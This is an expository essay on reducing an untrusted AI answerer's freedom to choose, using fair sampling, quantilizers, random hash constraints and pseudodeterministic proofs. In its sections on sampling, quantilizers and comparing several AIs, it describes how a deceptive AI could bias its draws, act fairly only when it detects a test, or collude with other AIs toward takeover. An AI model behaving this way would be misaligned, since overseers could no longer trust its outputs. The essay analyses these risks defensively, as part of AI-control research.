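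In *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (1986), Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani corrected such imbalances by counting valid answers. Two of the three valid answers include firm A, so the program buys from A with probability two-thirds. If it does, it then buys from B with probability one-half, because one of those two answers also includes B. Each answer therefore has a probability of exactly one-third. Exact counting is usually too hard, but they showed that a fast randomized program can use a solver to estimate the counts well enough for a nearly uniform draw.

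In *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) made the draw exactly uniform with the same kind of help. If answers have n bits and at most 2n² of them are valid, their program lists all the valid answers and picks one at random. Otherwise, it uses a random hash function to sort the valid answers into cells and has the solver confirm that every cell holds fewer than 2n². It then picks a cell at random, lists the valid answers in it, and draws a number from 1 to 2n². The program returns the answer with that number if the cell has one. Otherwise, it reports failure and can start again.

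The failures are what make the draw fair. Without them, an answer in a sparse cell would be likelier to come up than one in a crowded cell. With them, each valid answer has the same probability in each attempt,

1/(number of cells) × 1/(2n²),

however many others share its cell. An attempt succeeds at least 22 percent of the time, because nine times out of ten every cell holds at least n²/2 answers.

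Both methods assume that the solver answers correctly. An untrusted answerer in its place could falsely claim that there are at most 2n² valid answers. With 300 variables, the program would then draw from a list of up to 180,000 answers that the answerer supplied, as in the original proposal but with a longer list.

### How far do samplers reach?

For decades these methods were mainly of theoretical interest. Delannoy and Meel (2022), in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions*, ran both on 562 benchmark formulas with a limit of one hour. The 1986 method timed out on 544 and the later one on all 562. Their own sampler handled every formula. It estimates the number of solutions once, then uses random parity constraints to select a small subset of the solutions and draws from that subset.

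The sampler keeps each solution's probability within a factor of 1 + ε of uniform, where the user sets ε. A harmful answer is therefore at most 1 + ε times as likely as under a uniform draw. With ε at 0.1, the worst-case divergence is 0.14 bits.

UniGen, an older sampler of the same family, has a looser guarantee. By Delannoy and Meel's account, its ε has to exceed 1.71, so UniGen could make harm up to about 2.7 times as likely. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes it as the first sampler to combine a strong guarantee with problems of hundreds of thousands of variables. *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* (2014) explains that in many formulas, a small set of variables determines all the others, as a circuit's inputs determine the signals inside it. UniGen can handle such large problems because it applies its parity constraints only to that set.

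Samplers without a guarantee are far faster. Chip designers use them to test circuits on random inputs. In *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation*, Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman (2026) built a sampler that runs thousands of random searches at once on a graphics processor and discards those that reach a contradiction. It averaged more than two million samples a second on one set of circuits. It takes longer to find solutions when they are rare, and on some of the largest circuits it found none within a minute.

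An asker who consults an untrusted AI probably has a question that ordinary solvers can't answer. A sampler built on an ordinary solver can't answer it either, so fair sampling mostly protects askers who could have answered their questions without the AI.

### Why one sample can't show that the draw was fair

If an AI claims to have drawn its answer at random, the answer itself is no evidence for or against that claim. A fair draw is equally likely to produce any of the 2^40 valid answers, including one the AI had chosen beforehand.

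Many samples give better evidence, but a thorough test needs too many to be practical. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard statistical test, which compares how often each solution comes up, needs at least five samples per solution. For 2^40 solutions, that is about 5.5 trillion samples. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) could compare UniGen with an ideal sampler only on a problem with about 16,000 solutions, few enough to list.

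Tests that need less computation check summaries, such as how often each variable is true, how many variables are true at once, or how often a solution repeats. Zeyen and colleagues applied five tests to seven samplers, on 195 formulas that the latest version of UniGen could handle quickly. Only UniGen passed all five. SPUR, a sampler with a proof of uniformity, failed four. This is consistent with the proof, which covers the algorithm but not the program that implements it.

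SPUR's failure also weakens other results. Barbarik, a popular test, compares a sampler with a reference that the tester trusts to be uniform, and that reference is often SPUR. Nadel and colleagues ran Barbarik with SPUR as the reference. Their sampler passed on all 65 formulas they tested, with 1,836 samples for each, and so did CMSGen, an older sampler. But CMSGen's developers had tuned it until it passed Barbarik, and it failed all five of Zeyen and colleagues' tests.

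These samplers are biased by accident, and a deliberately biased one would be harder to catch. Suppose it draws fairly 999 times in a thousand and otherwise returns one of the 1.1 million harmful answers, a different one each time. Harm would be a thousand times as likely as under a fair draw, yet hardly any answer would repeat and the summaries would barely change. An AI that recognized a test could also draw fairly throughout it, then choose the answer itself on the question that mattered.

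Whether a choice is fair depends on how it is made, so the asker has to control the procedure. If the asker supplies the random bits and runs a published program on them, an auditor can rerun the program on the same bits and should get the same answer.

### Quantilizers

A draw that treats all valid answers alike ignores how good they are, but Jessica Taylor's quantilizer takes quality into account. It starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, ranks those actions by a score, and draws at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's research institute, gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and could score well by causing more deaths from some other disease. Few people would do that, so the base distribution gives it very little probability, and a quantilizer is unlikely to pick it.

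To see how much protection this gives, let D(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer goes down the ranking until the actions it has kept have a total base probability of q, counting only part of the last one if necessary. It then divides by q so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action's new probability Q(a) is therefore D(a)/q if the action is above the cutoff, 0 if it is below, and something in between at the cutoff. In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and no harm is negative, then

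expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of the base, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If one human plan in 10,000 is disastrous, drawing from the top tenth raises the risk to at most one in 1,000, and drawing from the top hundredth raises it to at most one in 100. The risk reaches these limits if all the disastrous plans are in the top fraction being drawn from.

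Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee. *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a method makes some action t times as likely as the base does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the method would then do t times the base's harm. To guarantee at most 1/q times the base's harm, a method must therefore make no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. It scores best under this limit by giving the top actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

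The proof assumes that harm is never negative. If ordinary actions sometimes do great good that the score misses, the base may look safe only because that good offsets the harm, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, which leaves copying the base as the only safe option.

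Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks where a program could score well by cheating, such as a pinball game in which it could trap the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilizers did better on the true goal than programs that maximized the score. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one task, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes an exact draw from the top share, but Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games.

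A trusted base is also hard to find for tasks that people can't do themselves. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, an AI that imitates its training data, but says that quantilizing may then add little. If the asker doesn't trust the model, they can't trust it as a base.

### The hash constraint as a quantilizer

An asker can't assume that an untrusted AI is designed as a quantilizer, but *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that a random hash constraint can impose nearly the same behavior from outside. With V valid answers, H of them harmful, and a hash range of m, the risk of a harmful answer is at most H/m. As m rises toward V, this limit falls toward H/V, the harmful share of the valid answers.

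If a quantilizer's base gives every possible string the same probability, and q is set so that the top share is exactly the valid answers, the quantilizer returns each of them with probability 1/V and does harm with probability H/V. The hash constraint's limit on the probability of harm approaches H/V from above. With 2^40 valid answers, 2^10 of them harmful, raising the range to 2^40 lowers the limit to one in a billion, the same as for the quantilizer.

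At the last step, when m equals V, one answer survives on average, but a fully random hash leaves none about 37 percent of the time, and each new draw adds to the risk. Fischer also describes how to imitate a non-uniform base by weighting the answers so that those likelier under it are likelier to survive.

The 1/q bound gives little protection here. For the formula with 300 variables and 2^60 satisfying assignments, q is 2^-240, so the bound allows up to 2^240 times the harm of a random string. The protection comes from harmful answers being rare among the valid ones. A uniform base distribution makes every string equally likely, so a design with room for twenty bits of irrelevant detail is about a million times as likely to come up as an equally good design with none.

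### When most valid answers are unsafe

A fair draw among valid answers picks a harmful one exactly as often as harmful answers occur among them. If gwern is right that computer systems are insecure by default, that could be most of the time. gwern distinguishes sins of omission, where a plan lacks a precaution, from sins of commission, where it contains something sinister. One of gwern's examples of omission is a hidden web service that leaks its own address, as such services do unless someone does extensive work to prevent it.

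Choosing at random among valid plans can be very risky. Suppose a safe plan needs ten precautions that the checker doesn't require, and each appears in half of the valid plans, independently of the others. Only one valid plan in 1,024 has all ten, so a fair draw is unsafe 99.9 percent of the time. The same objection applies to random constraints, fair sampling, and quantilizers whose base consists of careless plans. Random choice also loses the benefit of good judgment, since a well-meaning expert would have included the precautions.

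Fischer mostly accepted the distinction but thought that removing sins of commission was still extremely useful. If nobody has selected the plan for a hidden purpose, the asker faces only accidents and human attackers, which people have some experience with, rather than a superintelligent adversary. Asked about backdoors that exploit a compiler bug, Fischer argued that programs containing them should be very rare among all valid programs, so a random constraint would probably remove them. Fischer also expected a plan's side effects to be easier to limit once no adversary was choosing the plan.

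gwern answered that there is a superintelligent adversary anyway, made up of "all of the incentives and factions of humanity", and that a merely neutral AI is dangerous by default. Fischer agreed that the proposal doesn't solve this problem, and presented it as a tool for a developer with enough of a lead to be careful. Another commenter compared the remaining danger to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

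I think Fischer is right about backdoors and gwern about passwords.

 A compiler backdoor takes skill to build, so few valid programs will contain one by chance. A missing password takes no skill at all.

### Comparing several AIs

Putting the same question to several AIs and using an answer only if they all agree can help expose a dishonest AI when the question has one right answer, but it works poorly when many answers are valid. If a question has 2^40 valid answers and two honest AIs each pick one uniformly at random, they will agree about once in a trillion times. The asker would reject nearly every honest result, and an exact match would be a reason for suspicion.

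Even where there is one right answer, agreement is good evidence only if the AIs fail independently. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10 percent chance of lying. All three will lie one time in a thousand if the chances are independent, but one time in ten if they lie for a common reason, such as a flaw in shared training data. They may also tell the same lie without communicating, because the lie that benefits them most can be as obvious to all of them as the truth.

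In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer wants to compare AIs for the narrower purpose of catching one that withholds an answer another can find. Lucius suggested scrapping every AI that fails to answer and training a new one, but worried that the new AIs might cooperate with the scrapped ones in a long-term plan to take control and reward them all. Fischer thought this would take nearly perfect coordination, because each AI would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people could find the answer with other AIs' help, and a wrong guess would expose it.

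Asking one AI repeatedly gives even less independence. In gwern's database example, the asker requests the plan dozens of times, and the AI consistently chooses MongoDB, which only makes that choice look safer.

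## When can a canonical answer be computed or proved cheaply?

Comparing several AIs' answers would be far more useful if a rule outside their control singled out one canonical answer, because any disagreement would then mean that at least one AI had made an error or lied. The rule could pick the first valid answer in dictionary order, but that answer can be very hard to find and to confirm. Any other rule that picks one valid answer would also work, so the asker can look for a rule that makes the canonical answer easy to compute or prove.

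### Randomized algorithms that repeat themselves

In 2011, Gat and Goldwasser began the study of randomized algorithms that return the same answer on almost every run. As Goldwasser and colleagues state the condition, two runs of an algorithm A on the same question x, with independent coin flips r₁ and r₂, must satisfy

Pr[A(x, r₁) = A(x, r₂)] ≥ 1 − 1/poly(n),

where n is the length of the question and poly(n) grows like a fixed power of n. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudodeterministic, because the coin flips affect how it works but hardly ever what it returns.

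*Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) describes an early pseudodeterministic algorithm, which finds a point where a polynomial is not zero. Take p(x, y) = xy − x. Random values of x and y almost always work, but each run gives a different point. The pseudodeterministic algorithm first sets x = 0 and checks whether the remaining polynomial is zero everywhere. It is, so the algorithm tries x = 1, which leaves y − 1. It then tries y = 0, gets −1, and returns (1, 0). To check whether a polynomial is zero everywhere, the algorithm plugs in random numbers from a large range, because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere rarely gives zero at a random point. The algorithm uses randomness only for these yes-or-no checks, each of which has one right answer, so different runs almost always return the same point.

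Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron proved in 2013 that a problem that always has a valid answer has a fast pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a fast program that flips no coins itself could solve it using a randomized algorithm's answers to yes-or-no questions. Given a pseudodeterministic algorithm, the program can use such questions to find the canonical answer one bit at a time.

Canonical answers also make errors easier to remove. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and $MA \neq NP^{BPP}$ in Communication Complexity*, points out that running a pseudodeterministic algorithm repeatedly and taking the most common answer can raise its chance of success, because that answer is the canonical one. An ordinary randomized algorithm may give a different valid answer every time, so repetition doesn't help unless a checker can recognize the valid ones.

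An asker who can run the algorithm gets a canonical answer without trusting anyone. But an untrusted answerer could claim to have run it and return some other valid answer. The asker could find out only by running the algorithm.

### Proofs that an answer is canonical

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore defined pseudodeterministic proofs, in which the answerer exchanges messages with a checker that flips coins. For every question x that has a valid answer, one valid answer s(x) is canonical, and the protocol meets two conditions:

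- An honest answerer can make the checker output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever the answerer does, the checker outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.

If x has no valid answer, the checker rejects with probability at least 2/3. Repetition reduces all these error rates. Once the error is one in a billion, an answerer that prefers another valid answer can get it accepted at most one time in a billion. It can still choose between giving the canonical answer and forcing a rejection, which leaves it one bit of freedom.

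Someone who distrusts the answerer needs the second condition, because a pseudodeterministic algorithm guarantees only that its random choices won't change the answer. A pseudodeterministic proof also guarantees that a dishonest prover can't change it.

### Matching two copies of a network

Suppose two people have labeled the points of the same network differently. An isomorphism matches the points of one copy with those of the other so that connected pairs correspond to connected pairs. A symmetrical network has many isomorphisms. If 20 points are all connected to one another, every matching works, so an answerer can choose among 20! matchings, or about 2.4 × 10^18, which amounts to 61 bits of freedom.

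Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol that removes the answerer's freedom to choose among valid isomorphisms. The canonical isomorphism matches the first point with the earliest partner it can have, then does the same for the second point, and so on. The answerer sends an isomorphism and proves that no point could have had an earlier partner, given the matches already made.

For example, let one network be the chain a–b–c and the other the chain 1–2–3. The two valid matchings are (a1, b2, c3) and (a3, b2, c1), and the first is canonical. If the answerer sends the second, it has to prove that a can't be matched with 1 or 2.

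The claim about 2 is true. To test it, the checker marks a in one chain and 2 in the other, secretly picks one chain by coin flip, and shuffles the labels of that chain's unmarked points. It then asks the answerer which chain it picked. The answerer can always tell, because the mark is at an end in one chain and in the middle in the other.

The claim about 1 is false. This time both chains have the mark at an end, and they look exactly alike after the shuffle. The answerer can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

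A network with n points needs at most n(n − 1)/2 of these tests, or 190 for 20 points. The checker can run them all at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the network. Any other isomorphism differs from the canonical one somewhere, and the answerer has to defend a false claim there. Questions about the other claims don't help the answerer, because it could have generated similar ones itself.

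In a second version, the answerer first proves to the checker that it has described all the symmetries of one of the networks. It may then send any isomorphism it likes. The checker uses the symmetries to convert whichever isomorphism it receives into the same standard one, so the answerer's choice doesn't affect the output.

The answerer only needs to be able to solve isomorphism problems. Goemans and colleagues note that this can be done in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. The checker must keep its coin flips secret, since an answerer that saw them could pass every test. Protocols with public coins also exist, but the known conversion to public coins requires a much more powerful answerer.

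### Why the hardest questions resist

Nobody expects a protocol like this for NP-complete problems, such as satisfiability, which are the hardest in NP. The reason involves the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly broad classes of problems. In an NP problem, the question is whether a suitable answer exists. One level up, the question is whether some answer withstands every possible reply, and each further level adds another answer or reply. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the level below does not.

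In 1996, Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman showed that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if every satisfiable formula had one canonical satisfying assignment that a program could recognize quickly. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the result to checkers that flip coins and exchange a constant number of messages with the answerer. If any NP-complete problem had a protocol of this kind for a canonical answer, every level of the hierarchy above the third would equal the third. This holds for any rule that picks the canonical answer, not just dictionary order.

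The proof uses canonical answers to define a tournament between formulas. Whether at least one of two formulas is satisfiable is an NP question, so if the answer is yes, it has a canonical witness. The formula which that witness satisfies wins the match, so an unsatisfiable formula can never win.

When all satisfiable formulas of 1,000 bits are compared in pairs, at least one loses to at least half of the others. We put that formula on a list, remove it and every formula that beats it, and repeat with the rest. There are at most 2^1000 formulas and each round removes at least half of those left, so about 1,000 rounds remove them all. Every satisfiable formula is then either on the list or beats something on it. Showing that a formula loses to everything on the list therefore proves it unsatisfiable, and the canonical witnesses prove each loss. Unsatisfiable formulas would all have short refutations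 for anyone who has the right list, and this is known to collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

This argument doesn't work for ordinary witnesses, because when both formulas are satisfiable, an answerer could decide the match by choosing which assignment to send. The freedom to choose, which worries the asker, therefore also prevents satisfying assignments from proving much more than satisfiability.

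The theorem doesn't cover protocols with one round per variable, such as the Sum-Check proof that an assignment comes first. It also doesn't rule out random constraints, which pick out a different answer with each draw. And it concerns the worst cases of NP-complete problems, so canonical answers may still be easy to compute or prove for a narrower kind of problem.

### Cheap proofs in both directions

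The network protocol works because an answerer can efficiently prove that a matching exists or that none does, whichever is true. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in general, a problem has a constant-round pseudodeterministic proof exactly when a fast program could compute the canonical answer by asking yes-or-no questions for which the correct reply, whether "yes" or "no", always has a constant-round proof.

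Another case is finding a route through a network of one-way links, where the canonical route is the first in dictionary order among the shortest ones. To confirm it, a checker must verify at each step that no link earlier in that order leads to the destination in as few steps. Proving that no route exists takes only logarithmic memory, as does proving that one exists, so Goldwasser and colleagues could give canonical answers to every search problem of this kind.

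Goemans and colleagues looked for problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time but where checking a canonical answer is faster still. Their main example is linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. Suppose an asker wants to buy as many units as possible from firms A and B, with limits of 10 in total and 8 from either firm. Any purchase of 10 units with 2 to 8 from A is optimal. The canonical answer is the last one in dictionary order, with 8 units from A and 2 from B.

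To prove that this answer is canonical, the answerer adds a slight preference for A by maximizing 1.01a + b instead of a + b, where a and b are the amounts bought. The canonical answer scores 10.08. To check that no purchase can score higher, the checker only has to add the limit a + b ≤ 10 to one-hundredth of the limit a ≤ 8, which gives 1.01a + b ≤ 10.08. A purchase scores exactly 10.08 only if it meets both limits exactly, and only the canonical one does.

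With d variables and limits, checking takes about d² steps. Solving takes about as long as multiplying two d × d matrices, for which the best known exponent was about 2.37 when Goemans and colleagues wrote. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of mathematical proofs by an OpenAI model, describes a proof that this exponent is at most 2.25. The proof doesn't supply a multiplication algorithm, so it won't speed up solvers yet.

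Another example is 3-SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the answerer needs about n² steps to find the canonical triple and prove that it is canonical, which is hardly more than the simplest method needs to find any triple. The checker needs about n^1.5 steps. For a million numbers, that is a trillion steps for the answerer and a billion for the checker, leaving out logarithmic factors.

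### What does consistency cost?

When many answers are valid, a randomized algorithm can sometimes find one almost at once. An algorithm that must return the same answer every time may lose this advantage. Researchers measure the loss by comparing how many positions of the input each algorithm must read.

The standard test case is FIND1. The input is a string of N bits, at least half of them 1s, and a valid answer is any position that holds a 1. Checking an answer takes one look, and random sampling finds a valid one in at most two looks on average. Goldwasser, Impagliazzo, Pitassi and Santhanam proved in 2021 that a pseudodeterministic algorithm needs at least about √N looks, even on a quantum computer (cited in Aaronson, Gur and Li, *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms*, 2026). For a trillion bits, that means on the order of a million looks instead of two.

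Any problem whose answers can be found quickly by a randomized algorithm and checked quickly can be reduced to FIND1. Each possible sequence of the algorithm's coin flips becomes a 1 if it leads to a valid answer and a 0 if it doesn't. Finding a canonical 1 in this string gives canonical coin flips, which produce a canonical answer. Aaronson and colleagues use this to show that a quantum computer can always find a canonical answer in about (R + V) × √N looks, where R is the number of looks needed to find any valid answer and V is the number needed to check one.

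The lower bound for FIND1 applies to the worst-case string, which most askers won't encounter. An asker could publish a randomized program with a numbered list of seeds and accept the answer from the first seed that works. If half of all seeds work, this usually takes a couple of tries, and anyone can repeat it. It takes much longer only when the early seeds fail, either by chance or because someone designed the question to make them fail.

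The gap can be larger when answers are hard to check. Aaronson and colleagues divide an N-bit input into a fixed number of blocks, m. The blocks determine a hidden m-bit string, in which each bit is 1 if its block has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Any other m-bit string is a valid answer. With ten blocks, a random guess that ignores the input is valid 1,023 times in 1,024. A pseudodeterministic algorithm has to avoid the hidden string reliably, so it needs some information about that string. Getting this information takes a number of queries to the input proportional to N, even on a quantum computer.

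A quantum computer can sometimes give the same answer every time with far fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. In one problem, the algorithm must estimate how many 1s a string contains. The input also encodes one particular good estimate in a form that only a quantum computer can read quickly. A quantum computer needs about log N looks to give that estimate every time, while an ordinary pseudodeterministic algorithm needs about √N to solve the problem.

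Other researchers count the bits that two parties must exchange when each holds part of the input. In *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2026), Göös, Harms and colleagues ask the parties to say whether most of n hidden bits are 1s. If between one-third and two-thirds are 1s, either answer is valid. The parties can solve this by checking a few random positions, which takes about log n bits of communication, but a pseudodeterministic method needs at least roughly √n bits.

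Watson obtained a similar gap for a problem where the randomized method never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. The simpler version counts how many bits of the input a method reads. The input is an n-bit string. If one half is all 0s and the other has at least n/3 1s, the method must say which half has the 1s. For all other strings, "left" and "right" are both valid.

Suppose a pseudodeterministic algorithm reads at most n/20 positions. On a string of 0s, it must output one answer, say "right", at least two-thirds of the time. If we change a random 0 in the left half to a 1, the algorithm reads that position less than a third of the time, so it still outputs "right" more than a third of the time. But a pseudodeterministic algorithm must output each answer either at least two-thirds of the time or at most one-third, so it must still output "right" at least two-thirds of the time.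 We can repeat this until the left half has n/3 1s, and the algorithm will still output "right", which is now wrong. An ordinary randomized algorithm doesn't have this problem because its output probabilities can shift gradually from one answer to the other.

| Problem | Cost of any valid answer | Cost of a canonical answer | Easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND1 | about 2 looks | at least about √N looks, even for a quantum computer | yes |
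| Avoiding a hidden string | a constant number of looks at most | about N looks, even for a quantum computer | no |
| Estimating the number of 1s, with a quantum-readable hint | a constant number of looks | about √N looks, or log N for a quantum computer | no |
| Majority, between two parties | about log n bits exchanged | at least roughly √n bits | no |
| Which half has the 1s, between two parties | about log n bits exchanged | at least roughly √n bits | no |

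Only FIND1 describes an asker who has a good checker. Göös and colleagues note that their result doesn't extend to answers that are easy to check. It couldn't for one-bit answers, because an asker who can easily check both "no" and "yes" can try them in that order and keep the first that passes. They conjecture a similar gap for longer answers that are easy to check, but neither they nor Watson proved it.

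### What did the AI-produced proofs of late 2026 change?

A canonical answer is most convenient when a program can compute it without coin flips, since anyone can then rerun the program and get the same result. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a large set of proofs by an internal model. Several show that programs can do without coin flips in cases where nobody had been able to prove this before.

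One proof establishes that L = RL = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with logarithmic memory, which is enough for a fixed number of pointers into the input. RL and BPL are the versions that allow coin flips, with one-sided and two-sided error respectively. Because the three classes are equal, if a randomized algorithm can compute each bit of a canonical answer with logarithmic memory, a deterministic algorithm can too.

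Another proof gives a deterministic way to factor polynomials modulo a prime p in polynomial time. Spaenlehauer (2026), in *Deterministic Root-Finding over Finite Fields with Elliptic Curves*, reports that the best earlier method that relied on no unproven hypothesis took time that grew with √p. The new bound has an exponent of 10^12, and for a quadratic modulo 7 it is a number with about 950 billion digits. The result also does little to help produce canonical answers, because a polynomial has only one complete factorization, so the fast randomized methods already return the same factors on every run once they sort them.

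Once someone has found a suitable elliptic curve for a prime, Spaenlehauer's method uses it to find all the roots of any polynomial that splits completely, without randomness. A checker can certify the curve, and every suitable curve gives the same roots, so an untrusted answerer could supply the curve without influencing the result. A prototype handles primes above 2^63 on a laptop, but nobody has a fast deterministic way to find the curves.

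A third proof helps with non-residues, numbers that are not the remainder of any square modulo p. Modulo 7, the squares leave remainders 1, 2 and 4, so the smallest non-residue is 3. About half the numbers below p are non-residues, so one is easy to find at random. The smallest is an obvious canonical choice, but nobody had proved unconditionally that searching upward from 2 would always find it quickly.

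Xie reports that OpenAI's model proved a partial form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which says that Dirichlet L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. A standard argument then bounds the search for the smallest non-residue modulo a prime p. Each prime q up to x is given the weight log q, with a plus sign if q is a square modulo p and a minus sign if not. The new result implies that the total is below about x^(7/8) × (log px)². If every prime up to x were a square, the total would be about x, which is possible only while x is below about (log p)^16. An asker can therefore test 2, 3, 5 and so on in order and find the smallest non-residue in polynomial time.

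### The search for a canonical prime

Cryptographers would like canonical primes because an authority that publishes a prime may have chosen one with a hidden trapdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the authority could prove that its prime is the canonical one, which would show that it had no choice. In 2011, Gat and Goldwasser had asked whether a pseudodeterministic algorithm could produce an n-bit prime in polynomial time, and called this their most intriguing open problem.

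Finding a prime is easy, since about one in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits is prime and a fast test recognizes them. But each run of a random search finds a different one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* why the obvious rule, taking the first n-bit prime, isn't guaranteed to be fast. If Cramér's conjecture is true, the gaps between n-bit primes are never larger than about n², so the search would be short. But the best proven limit on the gaps is about 2^(0.525n), and the best known deterministic algorithm for finding an n-bit prime takes about 2^(0.5n) steps.

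Oliveira and Santhanam made the first breakthrough in 2017 with an algorithm for finding a canonical n-bit prime, which they obtained by considering two cases. If randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory, they can find the first n-bit prime. If they can't, some such problem is hard for them, and that hardness can be used to build a fairly short list of numbers that look random to any fast test. Primes are common among random numbers, so the list must contain some, and the algorithm returns the first. The algorithm takes 2^(n^ε) steps, for any positive ε, and works for infinitely many lengths n. Holden's *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems* (2018) extended the idea to every search problem whose solutions randomized algorithms can find and check quickly, but only for typical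 inputs.

Chen and colleagues reached polynomial time by repeating the two-case argument. They start with a brute-force search for the first n-bit prime, which takes about 2^n steps. Either a randomized algorithm can reproduce the result quickly, which solves the problem at that length, or the search is hard enough to yield a list of much longer numbers that includes a prime. Making this list still takes only exponential time in n, which is much faster than finding the longer primes by brute force. They then apply the same argument to the new method. The length grows faster than the time at each step, so after about log n steps one of the methods must run in polynomial time. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, a 2026 paper, adapts this approach to prove that some problems need very large circuits.

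The algorithm succeeds at infinitely many lengths, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success at any particular length, such as 2,048 bits. At other lengths it may report failure, though it almost never returns a second prime. In 2023, nobody had a subexponential pseudodeterministic algorithm that worked at all lengths. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the October results in theoretical computer science and related fields, includes no construction of primes. The Riemann hypothesis, now proved, guarantees a prime within about √x × log x of any large number x, but searching that range could still take about 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit number.

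Chen and colleagues also point out that their canonical prime depends on the code of the primality test, so two programs that accept the same numbers can lead to different primes. A dishonest authority could therefore write a million harmless variations of the test and publish the one that produced the prime it wanted, much as a saboteur could try a million procedures for generating an elliptic curve.

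In practice, anyone can find the first 1,024-bit prime by testing numbers upward from 2^1023, and will probably need to test no more than a few thousand. Nobody could have chosen that prime for a hidden purpose, but it would be a poor one for encryption because it equals a power of two plus a small number, a special form that makes the number field sieve much faster. The asker could avoid this by starting the search at the hash of a public constant, but somebody would then have to choose the constant and the hash function.

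## Where do canonical forms already work in practice?

Some of an answerer's freedom is only a choice between ways of writing the same thing. An asker can remove this freedom without any proof from the answerer by running every valid answer through a trusted program, N, that rewrites it in a standard form. Programmers call this normalization. For every valid answer y, N(y) must be equivalent to y, and N must give exactly the same result for equivalent answers.

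Suppose an asker wants three roads that connect four towns, A, B, C and D, and the answerer returns "C–B, D–C, A–B". A program puts the letters of each road in alphabetical order, then sorts the roads, which gives "A–B, B–C, C–D". The three roads can be listed in six orders, and each road can be written in two directions, so there are 48 ways to write this network, and the program turns them all into the same list. Sixteen different three-road networks connect the towns, so the answerer starts with 768 valid strings, or 9.6 bits of freedom, not counting the option of not answering. Rewriting the answer this way removes 5.6 of these bits. The other four are the choice of which roads to build.

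The asker should run the checker on the sorted list, not the original, so that a bug in the sorting can't let an invalid answer through.

Normalization also helps with Fischer's hash constraint, which counts every rewording of a harmful plan as a separate harmful string. If the checker hashes the normalized plan instead, the plan counts once, and with a hash range of 2^30 it has about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

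### Networks with arbitrary labels

Town names matter, but many networks have arbitrary labels, such as the numbers a chemist gives to a molecule's atoms. If the four towns were interchangeable, only two networks would remain, a chain and a star, and the four bits would shrink to one. To find the standard form, the program first has to decide which point to call 1, so sorting alone isn't enough. There are 2.4 × 10^18 ways to number 20 points.

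*Practical graph isomorphism, II* (McKay and Piperno, 2013) explains how the programs nauty and Traces avoid trying every possible labeling of a graph's points. They start by giving every point the same color. They then split each color according to how many neighbors of each color its points have, and repeat this until nothing changes. This process is called refinement. In a chain a–b–c–d, it stops at two colors, because the ends have one neighbor and the middle points have two.

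To get further, the program gives one point its own color and refines again. If it picks a, then b is next to a and c is not, so all four points now have different colors. The program uses the colors as numbers. If a is 1, d is 2, b is 3 and c is 4, the network becomes 1–3, 2–4, 3–4. Picking a was arbitrary, so the program also has to try d. Starting with d gives the same list, which shows that the chain is symmetrical.

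Larger networks require a series of such picks, which form a tree with a complete numbering at the end of each branch. The program compares the numberings by a rule that ignores the original labels, and keeps the one that ranks highest. It can skip a branch that already ranks below the best one so far, or that repeats another branch under a known symmetry. Nauty follows one branch to the end before it tries the next. Traces works through the tree level by level, which lets it discard lower-ranking branches sooner. It looks for symmetries by following a random path down from each point it reaches.

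Most networks are easy for these programs. Neuen and Schweitzer (2017) report in *Benchmark Graphs for Practical Graph Isomorphism* that the programs readily handle ordinary networks with tens of thousands of points, and that running time grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Four of the five programs tested took between 6 and 15 seconds to match two scrambled copies of a network with 900,000 points.

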